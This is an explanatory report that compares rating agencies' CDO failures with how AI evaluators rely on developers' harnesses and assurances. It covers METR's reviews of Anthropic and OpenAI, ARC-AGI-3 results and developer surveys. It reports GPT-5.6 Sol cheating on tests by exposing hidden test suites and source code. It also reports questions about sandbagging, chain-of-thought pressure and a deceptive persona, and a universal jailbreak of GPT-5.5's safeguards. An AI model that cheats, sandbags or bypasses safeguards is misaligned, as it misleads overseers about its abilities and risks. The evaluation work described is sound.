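The agencies had established models for ordinary CDOs but did not always follow them. Griffin and Tang found that, on average, 75.5% of a CDO was rated AAA, while the agency's own model justified only 63.4%. The agencies adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases. On a $100 million CDO, the average figures mean that $24.5 million of lower tranches would absorb losses before the AAA tranche did, a third less than the $36.6 million required under the model.

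The agency made its largest adjustments to the CDOs with the least favourable model results. For the lowest fifth, the model supported a AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points. For the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing. As a result, CDOs with very different pools had AAA tranches of similar size.

Griffin and Tang found that good reasons for an agency to go beyond its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal, explained very little of the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also more likely to suffer downgrades later, even after accounting for the type of CDO and the year of issue. If the adjustments had reflected real strengths that the model missed, these CDOs should have held up better.

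The agency was also lenient about the default standard in its model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA tranches met only the default limit it had published for AA, one full grade lower. From about that month, new CDOs mostly met the AAA limit, but the agency kept applying the looser one to older CDOs. Griffin and Tang could find no announcement of a change. The looser limit mattered less than the adjustments, adding only about 2.7 percentage points to the average AAA tranche. Taking both into account, Griffin and Tang (2012) concluded in the published version of their study that the AAA tranches on average had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade.

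These findings are consistent with arrangers asking for the adjustments, but they don't prove it. An arranger with a target size for its AAA tranche would want larger adjustments where the model allowed a smaller tranche, and the adjustments follow that pattern. Something Griffin and Tang couldn't observe might still explain the findings, and this is hard to check because the agencies kept poor records of why they departed from their models.

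### Shopping for ratings, or models that were simply wrong?

Rating shopping means choosing the agency that will give the highest rating or has the loosest criteria. If it was common, securities with only one rating should have done worse, because the issuer may have left out less favourable agencies. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on about 30,000 tranches in the pools of 534 CDOs. After they allowed for the type and age of the securities, tranches with one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Tranches rated only by S&P were the most likely to be downgraded.

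However, only about 6% of the tranches had a single rating, and more than 80% had two or three. Benmelech and Dlugosz therefore doubt that ratings shopping caused the collapse. They add that a second rating is not a complete safeguard, because an issuer negotiating with two agencies can threaten to drop one, and both may then relax their standards.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. The two agencies often disagreed considerably about correlations and even asset quality, yet they typically gave AAA ratings to tranches of identical size. An agency tended to adjust its result upwards when its rival's assumptions were more lenient. Benmelech and Dlugosz's apparently contrary results reveal little about CDOs, because their sample consisted mostly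 of mortgage securities and included only 35 CDO tranches with a single rating.

A competing explanation is that the agencies' models were wrong regardless of who supplied the inputs. Standard & Poor's (2013) argued along these lines when the US Department of Justice threatened to sue it over its 2007 CDO ratings. The company said that other agencies had independently given the same ratings and that virtually everyone had failed to predict the full extent of the housing downturn. If agencies adjusted their results to match each other, the identical ratings are weak evidence that S&P's were reasonable. The argument about the downturn is stronger because the Committee also found that market participants widely shared the agencies' misjudgement.

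There is plenty of evidence that the models contained errors. The agencies counted mortgages from different parts of the country as diversification, which failed when house prices fell nationwide. Two practitioners quoted by Benmelech and Dlugosz had warned about this type of mistake in 2003, writing that no model that assumed borrowers defaulted independently could reproduce the waves of corporate defaults seen in the United States and Japan. In 2004 Moody's adopted a new method for CDOs backed by asset-backed securities. A rough calculation by the structured finance specialist Arturo Cifuentes suggested that its assumptions were more relaxed than the old ones, though he did not consider this conclusive.

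Griffin and Tang's figures suggest that errors about housing, in both the models and the ratings of the underlying securities, caused more of the downgrades than generosity beyond the model did. CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage securities, received the smallest average adjustment, at 8.1 percentage points, but 78.6% of their AAA tranches had been downgraded by July 2009. CDOs backed by corporate loans received the largest adjustment of the main types, at 16 points, and only 30% of their AAA tranches had been downgraded, although more were under review. If generosity beyond the model had been the main cause, the corporate-loan CDOs should have done worse. Among CDOs of the same type, the size of the adjustment still helped to predict which ones would be downgraded.

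The two explanations also reinforce each other. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that issuers who know about a mistake that makes an agency's model lenient will take their business to that agency. Issuers' access to the model could therefore have spread an agency's own error further.

An agency could have found some of these errors more easily than others. S&P could have caught the error in the 15% volatility figure with one calculation from market data. But it could not have measured from its data how mortgages would default together in a nationwide fall in house prices, because its data on subprime loans included no such fall.

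## What changes when an evaluator uses the developer's test harness?

S&P rated ABN AMRO's Rembrandt notes with a model adapted from the bank's own. An evaluator that tests an AI model in the developer's harness is also judging a product with a tool its maker helped build. The choice of harness can change a result a great deal. Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% in the standard one. However, the developer may not always want a high score, and its harness does not always produce the higher one.

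### How a harness affects a score

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into a simple two-dimensional game without explaining the rules or the goal. The model has to work them out by making moves, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. It needs information about its earlier moves to do this, but a language model retains nothing between requests. The harness must therefore send it a record of the game so far, and the model cannot use anything the harness leaves out.

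OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A model that learned on move 10 what a red block does might have to relearn it on move 300. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises older material to make room for new. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

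Tools can affect results as much as memory does. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, also ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it execute code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program for navigation, then one for combat and another for moving patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

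A harness can also let a model recover from mistakes. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single error ruins the attempt, the chance of finishing is

0.95^50 ≈ 8%

Now suppose the harness reports each failed step and allows one more try. A step then fails only if both tries fail, and the chance of finishing becomes

(1 − 0.05²)^50 ≈ 88%

This assumes that the harness catches every error and that the second try is independent of the first, so real gains will be smaller. But it shows why harnesses matter more for long tasks than for single questions.

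Some harnesses are designed to prevent mistakes instead. METR mostly uses two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe, which it described in a February 2026 note. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Only the highest-rated action is carried out. These extra steps use tokens, and a run ends when its token budget runs out. An evaluator that sets a small budget may therefore fail a model that was still making progress.

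The scoring rules then turn the runs into a number, which can depend heavily on how the evaluator counts cheating. GPT-5.4's apparent time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 when METR disallowed successes that came from cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR treated the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Formatting problems can also distort a score. When METR connected Codex and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) to its own tasks, the scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks.

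### Why OpenAI wants evaluators to use Codex

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI calls a low score a measurement failure if it results from an avoidably weak setup. OpenAI's own evidence is that GPT-5.5 did better on cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) when the harness used compaction. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would therefore have underestimated the model.

OpenAI also cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which has less of a stake in the result. When the institute raised the token budget in its cyber range tests from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the largest budget, so even the higher score was a lower bound. OpenAI recommends that evaluators say when a score is a lower bound. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success, which is the cost of an attempt divided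 by the chance that it works. If an attempt costs $20 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $400 on average. Many attackers could afford that, even though a 5% success rate may look harmless.

OpenAI asks evaluators to run a baseline in Codex, which it calls a "common floor" for its models. Customers are likely to run a model in something like Codex, so an evaluator that tests it through a bare interface may miss what an ordinary customer can do with it. The request is fairly modest because evaluators can still run other harnesses too. Codex's command-line version is also open source, so evaluators can read the code before relying on it.

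In July 2026 OpenAI went further and advised anyone comparing models to rely on evaluations that retain reasoning and use compaction, as its products do. This advice is harder to accept from a company whose models are among those being compared, but the argument for a strong setup doesn't depend on who makes it, and the UK institute's result supports it. OpenAI's evidence does not establish that the developer's harness is the strong setup.

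### METR's tests of Codex and Claude Code

METR compared its own harness with OpenAI's Codex harness in late 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The model had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes in METR's harness, and METR estimated a horizon of less than an hour in Codex. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR could not run both harnesses on exactly the same tasks. METR suspected that Codex was suited to slightly different workflows from those METR's tasks required. The model also seemed to do worse in a simple harness with automatic compaction than in METR's usual one, though METR had spent much less time refining the simple harness.

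In a more careful comparison, reported in the February 2026 note, METR ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, it used a bootstrap, which redraws the set of results at random many times and recalculates the time horizon for each draw. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second favored Triframe.

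Transcripts of the runs point to a reason. People mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively and often check the agent's work, whereas METR's tasks leave the model alone. GPT-5 often ended its Codex runs with a short report to the user, sometimes offering to do more, although there was no user. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end, realised that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. A harness that suits a developer's customers can be a poor way to find out what a model can do unsupervised.

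METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million to check whether the smaller budget had held Claude Code back. The time horizon barely changed. This contrasts with the UK institute's result, so an evaluator can't assume that more tokens will help on every kind of task.

There are other reasons for caution. METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might have worked much better in Codex, although METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. METR's connections to the two harnesses were still rough, and better prompting might have helped moderately. METR developed its own harnesses while working on this kind of task, which may have given those harnesses an advantage. The models are also now about a year old or older, and if developers increasingly train models inside their own harnesses, the results could be different for a 2026 model.

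Gundlach, Brown and colleagues consider whether models do better in a harness they were trained in. They analyze the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one harness on each of several benchmarks. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, whereas outsiders can only adjust the harness. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, which involves reproducing scientific results, but Gundlach and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether joint training was the reason.

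### The same harness can help one model and hinder another

An evaluator could run every model in the same neutral harness instead of the developer's, but this treats the models equally only if the harness suits them equally well.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses using five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The study tested the models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and planned three attempts at each question. The harnesses were ReAct, one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that had the model write a complete plan before carrying it out.

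On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst harness was only 6 percentage points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This was true of the Anthropic models on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of them, had the largest gap.

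The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that failed because of a software fault on Anthropic's side. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search function, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how the harness organised the work. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which makes the results less representative of how people use the models. Even a 14-point gap could easily change a comparison. GPT-5.5, which scored 82% in its best harness, looks far better than Opus in ReAct but slightly worse than Opus in its best harness.

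Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of interaction with more models. On GAIA, switching from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one improved some models and made others worse. The ranking of models changed substantially with the harness on most of the benchmarks, but it mostly held on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. In some cases one harness reached the same accuracy as another at about a hundredth of the cost. An evaluator with a fixed budget and an inefficient harness may therefore run out of money before finding the limit of what a model can do.

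None of these studies found a harness that was best for every model. An evaluator that picks one "neutral" harness therefore also influences the result, even if it has no stake in which model scores highest.

### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize now tests models in two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI, these are the retained reasoning and compaction described above.

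| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't name the harness, but it is too high to be the Standard score.)

The choice of harness changes which company's model scores higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by about 2 in the Provider Adapter. The harness also affected scores more than reasoning effort did. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Its 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

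The developer's setup probably made much more difference here than in METR's tests because the alternatives were so different. ARC Prize deliberately keeps its Standard harness minimal because it believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. METR designs its harnesses to get good work out of a model over long tasks. A developer's harness that greatly outperforms a minimal one may therefore do little better than a competent one.

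The developer's setup also may not be the best available. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness called Schema, in which the model writes each game's mechanics as a program, tests the program against what happens and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Schema reran the games that had gone badly and kept the better score, which inflates its advantage somewhat but can hardly explain a gap of 57 points. An evaluator that took the result with OpenAI's settings as the limit of the model's ability would have greatly underestimated the model.

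The Provider Adapter arguably makes the comparison with humans fairer, because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and the adapter lets a model do the same. Its scores also shouldn't be dismissed as inflated, then. But ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that passes from one request to the next, because OpenAI keeps it hidden, so the evaluator gets a better measurement of what the model can do with less insight into how it did it.

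### When a developer wants a low score

A bank selling a CDO always wanted a higher rating, so anyone worried about its influence knew to check whether the rating was too high. An AI developer may want a high or a low score, depending on what the score is used for.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised a 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how that figure spread in comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's own early coverage repeated it. But the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, about 8 times its predecessor's score rather than 13. The higher figure was genuine, because OpenAI used documented features available to any customer, but the comparison was misleading in OpenAI's favour.

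A low score helps when a developer wants to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, which is what METR concluded about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR started from the model's time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes and projected that OpenAI's models might, in the worst case, reach 13 hours and 25 minutes over the next six months. It considered anything below 20 hours too short to pose either of the two catastrophic risks it was assessing: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that survives and spreads outside human control.

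The worst case was about five times the measured horizon. If METR had measured the model only in Codex and found a horizon of an hour, the same multiple would have given a worst case of about five hours. METR would have reached the same conclusion with a much larger apparent margin of safety, partly because the harness didn't suit the tasks. For a later model, the difference could determine whether the projection crosses the 20-hour threshold. The low result did no harm here because METR had run Codex only to check that it was not seriously underestimating the model, and it kept the higher figure from its own harness.

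OpenAI asks for a common floor, and its playbook also asks for the strongest credible elicitation. That is the right policy for a safety assessment, even though it can produce results that are inconvenient for the company. But evaluators often work to a release date, and one with only a few days might meet the floor by running the baseline in Codex and do nothing else. On METR's evidence, that could underestimate the model by more than half.

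Sometimes the two interests apply to the same skill. OpenAI's launch announcement also advertised GPT-6 Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Customers who defend networks may want such a model, but a reviewer deciding whether it is safe to release will see the same score as evidence of danger.

In tests of safeguards, a weak attack harness helps the developer, who benefits if the attack fails. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had provided. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern and preserved it over a long series of steps. An evaluator that typed in each request by hand could have underestimated the weakness. OpenAI adds that an evaluator can also exaggerate a danger by giving the attacker a larger budget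 than any real attacker would have, which is a fair point, though a developer has reason to make it.

### Matching the harness to the claim

A model's highest measured score in any harness is a lower bound on the share of tasks it could complete in the best possible harness, provided the score excludes cheating and answers the model had already seen. The true share may be much higher, because nobody has tried every harness.

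A good result in any harness, including the developer's, can therefore show that a model is able to do something, as long as the evaluator confirms that the success was real. A bad result is much weaker evidence that the model *cannot* do it. To support that claim, an evaluator has to try several strong harnesses and keep raising the budget until the results stop improving. The developer's harness provides useful evidence, but using it alone would let the developer, who benefits from a low score, decide how hard to look for the capability.

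OpenAI's playbook similarly separates claims about capability, comparison and safeguards. Gundlach and colleagues add that anyone who wants to know how a model will perform in ordinary use should test it in the harness people will use. The table combines these recommendations with the results above.

| Claim | Suitable harness | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task | Any harness, with checks for cheating | The success is not genuine |
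| The model cannot do a task | The best of several, including the developer's and the evaluator's own | All of them are too weak |
| One model is better than another | The same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for every model | The chosen harness suits one model better |
| Customers will get a certain performance | The product's own harness | Customers use the model differently |
| A safeguard will withstand an attack | The strongest one that a realistic attacker could build | The attacker has too few or too many resources |

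One evaluation often has to support more than one of these claims. The simplest solution is to run the developer's harness and an independent one on the same tasks, with the same scoring, and report both results. Starace points out that even one extra harness can show whether a score is fragile.

If the two scores are close, the evaluator's conclusion probably doesn't depend much on who built the harness. If they are far apart, the evaluator can look for the reason and use the score that fits the claim, which for a safety assessment is normally the higher one. METR's own harness produced the higher score for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while the developer's features produced it for GPT-6.2 Astra, and either result would have been hard to predict. Running both harnesses prevents a developer from making a model look safer just by supplying a harness that suits the tasks badly. The second score would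 also reveal if the developer presented a gain from the harness as a gain from the model.

Picking the higher of two scores tends to overstate an agent's ability, because some of the difference between runs is luck. METR illustrated the problem by calculating the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. The result was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR thought no real agent could come close to 10 hours with one attempt per task. An evaluator should therefore compare whole runs and not choose the better harness separately for each task. If the decision is important, the evaluator can repeat the higher-scoring setup on new tasks.

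Using two harnesses can't fully remove the evaluator's dependence on the developer. Both run a model that the developer supplies, and results from both will underestimate the model if the developer keeps a better technique private. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but METR could not verify this. Outside efforts such as Schema provide a partial check, because they sometimes find what both the developer and the evaluator have missed. But they usually appear after a model's release, too late to inform the decision about whether to release it.

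Readers also need to see both scores. In September 2026, ARC Prize committed to publishing both sets of results on its leaderboard with clear labels. Its separate results page still lists one score per model, and the same column includes GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the Standard harness and GPT-6.2's 100% from the Provider Adapter.

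## How far can an evaluator rely on a developer's documents and assurances?

An evaluator with good harnesses can learn a lot about what a model does but very little about how the company trained it. Suppose two models give the same answers in every test, and neither writes down a plan to deceive. One developer penalised its model during training for writing such plans, while the other left its model's reasoning alone. The absence of deceptive plans is poor evidence about the penalised model and much better evidence about the other, but an outsider can't tell from ordinary tests which model is which.

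Outsiders also cannot observe how much computing power the developer used for training, how earlier versions of the model behaved, or how the developer uses the model internally. An evaluator that refused all documents from the developer would have no evidence on these points, so refusing would not make it more independent.

The developer's account can still be wrong, either because the company benefits from a particular answer or because the person answering doesn't know the truth. METR has tried several ways of dealing with this in its work with Anthropic and OpenAI.

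### METR's assurance checklist

METR writes down the assumptions that its conclusion needs and asks the developer to confirm each of them. It did this with OpenAI for GPT-5 in 2025, and then with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the questions. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

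- it had not trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability;
- the model had no surprising features that METR didn't know about, such as a scratchpad shared between many copies;
- the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible token and the next, where it could reason without leaving a trace;
- nobody had summarised or altered the chain of thought, trained it to win human approval, or penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating;
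- at no point in training had anyone seen the model sandbag, which means perform badly on purpose;
- METR's access was good enough to get performance close to the best that Anthropic had seen internally.

Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR also asked the company to let employees read the answers. An employee who knows that an answer is wrong can then object.

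Several of these questions cover only what the company knows, such as whether there is any "known reason" to think the chain of thought is misleading. A developer that has never looked for such a reason can truthfully say it knows of none, so the value of its answer depends on how thoroughly it looked. The sandbagging question is better because METR also asked Anthropic to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have detected the behaviour.

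METR's late 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how much an evaluation can depend on the developer's answers. METR published each of its assumptions beside a summary of what OpenAI had told it. The last column of the table below adds how an outsider could check.

| METR's assumption | OpenAI's assurance | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead METR | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities or directly train the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Signs of sandbagging in the chain of thought, unless training had removed them |
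| The model is not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its capabilities fit the growth in training compute, and its reasoning is no harder to monitor than METR would assume | Whether test results follow the trend, but not the compute figures |
| METR's results agree with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knows of nothing that directly contradicts them and has shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Whether other users find a much better technique, usually after release |
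| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work or security at OpenAI | OpenAI does not rely on it for critical safety functions or let it perform security-critical ones without some human oversight | Very little |
| The assumptions behind METR's 20-hour upper limit are reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them | Nothing, because readers don't know what the information was |

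METR said it had not independently verified these assurances and had assumed they were true. It set the tasks and scored the runs itself when it measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, but it needed the assurances to get from that measurement to a conclusion about risk. If OpenAI had suppressed the model's abilities, the measured horizon would be too low, and so would METR's projection that OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months.

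METR looked for contradictory evidence. It read the model's reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging, and the results fitted the historical trend and other benchmark scores. But METR called its evidence on this point weak, and some of those benchmark scores also came from OpenAI. The checks made a large deception less likely but did not show that each assurance was true.

S&P's mistake with the Rembrandt notes was to accept the bank's figure for volatility when it could have calculated the true one from market data. METR could not check most of what OpenAI told it this way, so it did the next best thing and told readers what it was assuming, although not always in full. Sato, of METR, said that the public report on GPT-5 left out details and specific language from the checklist, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers at all.

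### The answer that Anthropic corrected

In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, and Anthropic first indicated that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its risk report and later published information about such pressure on several of its models, including Opus 4.

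The mistake seems to have come from miscommunication inside Anthropic about its training methods. That makes the episode more worrying in one way, because even an honest company can give a false assurance, so an evaluator can't protect itself just by choosing honest partners. A large developer may have many teams that change how a model learns, and whoever fills in a checklist may not know what all of them did.

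The correction affected the substance of METR's review. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning while carrying out a complex plan, so monitoring would probably reveal a deceptive motive. METR replied that a model might learn to leave misaligned goals out of its written reasoning without planning the omission, especially if training had put pressure on that reasoning. METR classed this as one of three significant issues in the final version of its review. It lowered METR's confidence slightly, but METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, so the same wrong answer about a more capable model could have changed the conclusion.

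METR also tried to verify the checklist by asking to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the checklist.

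One consistent interview is weak evidence. Suppose an answer is wrong, and let q be the chance that any given employee knows this and mentions it. If the employees' knowledge is independent, the chance that n interviews reveal the error is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 20%, one interview would reveal the error 20% of the time and ten would reveal it 89% of the time. For the chain of thought, q was probably much lower, because finding the evidence took an internal investigation. Interviewing people who worked on the relevant training would help more than adding interviews with people who didn't. METR's two checks also interfere with each other, because the more employees read the answers and have a chance to object, the fewer remain who can give an account without having seen them.

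METR achieved more with written follow-up questions than with the interview. It also asked about four other matters: how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of the model, the growth in effective compute between models, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with improvements in the algorithms that use it. Anthropic supplied evidence on the monitors and the persona and said it had received no relevant whistleblower reports.

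METR could not directly verify the effective compute figures. They mattered because Anthropic's case rested partly on Opus 4 being only a modest step beyond models that people already understood, which would make surprising abilities less likely. An evaluator can still test whether such a figure is plausible. If a developer reports a small increase in compute but the model performs far better than its predecessor, the discrepancy needs explaining. Anthropic shared an analysis of whether Opus 4's final score on a coding benchmark matched predictions made early in training. Such a check can expose a large error but would probably miss a small one.

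The exchange also changed what the public read. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response. METR had the unredacted report, so it could confirm that the public version marked every redaction where it occurred. It judged the redactions reasonable.

### The survey of 16 employees

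In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so they could no longer rule out that ability. The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold.

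Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that five of the 16 participants initially chose something other than the lowest-risk answer. Anthropic messaged these five directly to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its published summary, Anthropic said that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

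That was inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question and, in the company's view, "was clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* proposed a more accurate summary, in which one participant had not directly answered and the other fifteen had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

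The choice of people to contact matters more than the missing answer. Checking answers on only one side biases a survey, even without any pressure. Suppose 20 of 100 employees believe a model may meet a threshold and 80 don't, but a tenth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 26 people say the model may meet the threshold, 18 who mean it and 8 who misread. If the company contacts only those 26, it corrects the 8 mistakes but never finds the 2 people who wrongly gave the reassuring answer, so the final count is 18 instead of 20. The error is small in this example, but it always makes the model look less capable.

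Social pressure could add to the bias, because it may be harder to tell a colleague in conversation that a model is dangerous than to tick a box. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly. But METR received only summaries of the follow-ups, which were written by Anthropic and supported its claim. METR would have needed the messages to judge how Anthropic had phrased its questions and whether the respondents had really changed their minds.

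A larger problem was the wording of the lowest-risk option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, all 16 would have chosen it, and Anthropic could have published the same summary, even though those answers would hardly support the claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

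METR also thought the survey's presentation might have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's introduction told employees that their answers were a main input to "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic's report left out the word "modest" when describing the scaffold improvements, which made the result seem slightly stronger than it was.

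Most of these objections came from reading the questionnaire, which Anthropic had shared privately. A reader of the published report could not have raised several of them. An evaluator that must rely on a developer's survey should therefore ask for the questions and original answers as well as the results.

METR doubted that employees could have answered accurately even if the survey had been better, because its own research had found a gap between how much people think AI helps them and how much it does. The median respondent to METR's May 2026 survey of AI users reported working three times as fast with AI tools (METR, 2026). METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group it studied, perhaps because they knew about the earlier research.

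If Anthropic's employees also overrated AI, their answers would have exaggerated Opus 4.6's abilities, which would make the survey more reassuring. But estimating today's benefit is different from predicting what a model could do with better tools in three months' time. METR especially doubted that people could make such predictions about models they hadn't used much.

METR also objected that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, and no improvement to the survey would have answered this objection. A model that cannot fully replace researchers might still do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction, which could speed up AI progress enormously.

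Anthropic sent METR more evidence in correspondence, including benchmark results, an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR found this helpful but insufficient, and its agreement still depended on outside evidence. Some of that evidence came from months of public use, which an evaluator reviewing a model before release would not have had.

### When the evaluator's own test fails

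METR's own test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, was much less helpful. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the contents of a secret test suite. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

An evaluator can count a cheating attempt as a failure, count it as a success or discard it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, and it honestly solves two, honestly fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator discards the four attempts and 60% if cheating counts as success. This choice can therefore move the time horizon a long way. METR reported all three results:

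| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

It isn't clear whether evaluators should count attempts in which a model cheats as failures, count them as successes, or discard them. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

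METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. The 20-hour threshold that METR had used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max falls within the standard method's confidence interval and far below the estimate that discards cheating, so METR's main test could no longer settle the question it had helped to settle seven months earlier.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It cited the long-term trend in AI capabilities and scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared as reasons to think the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

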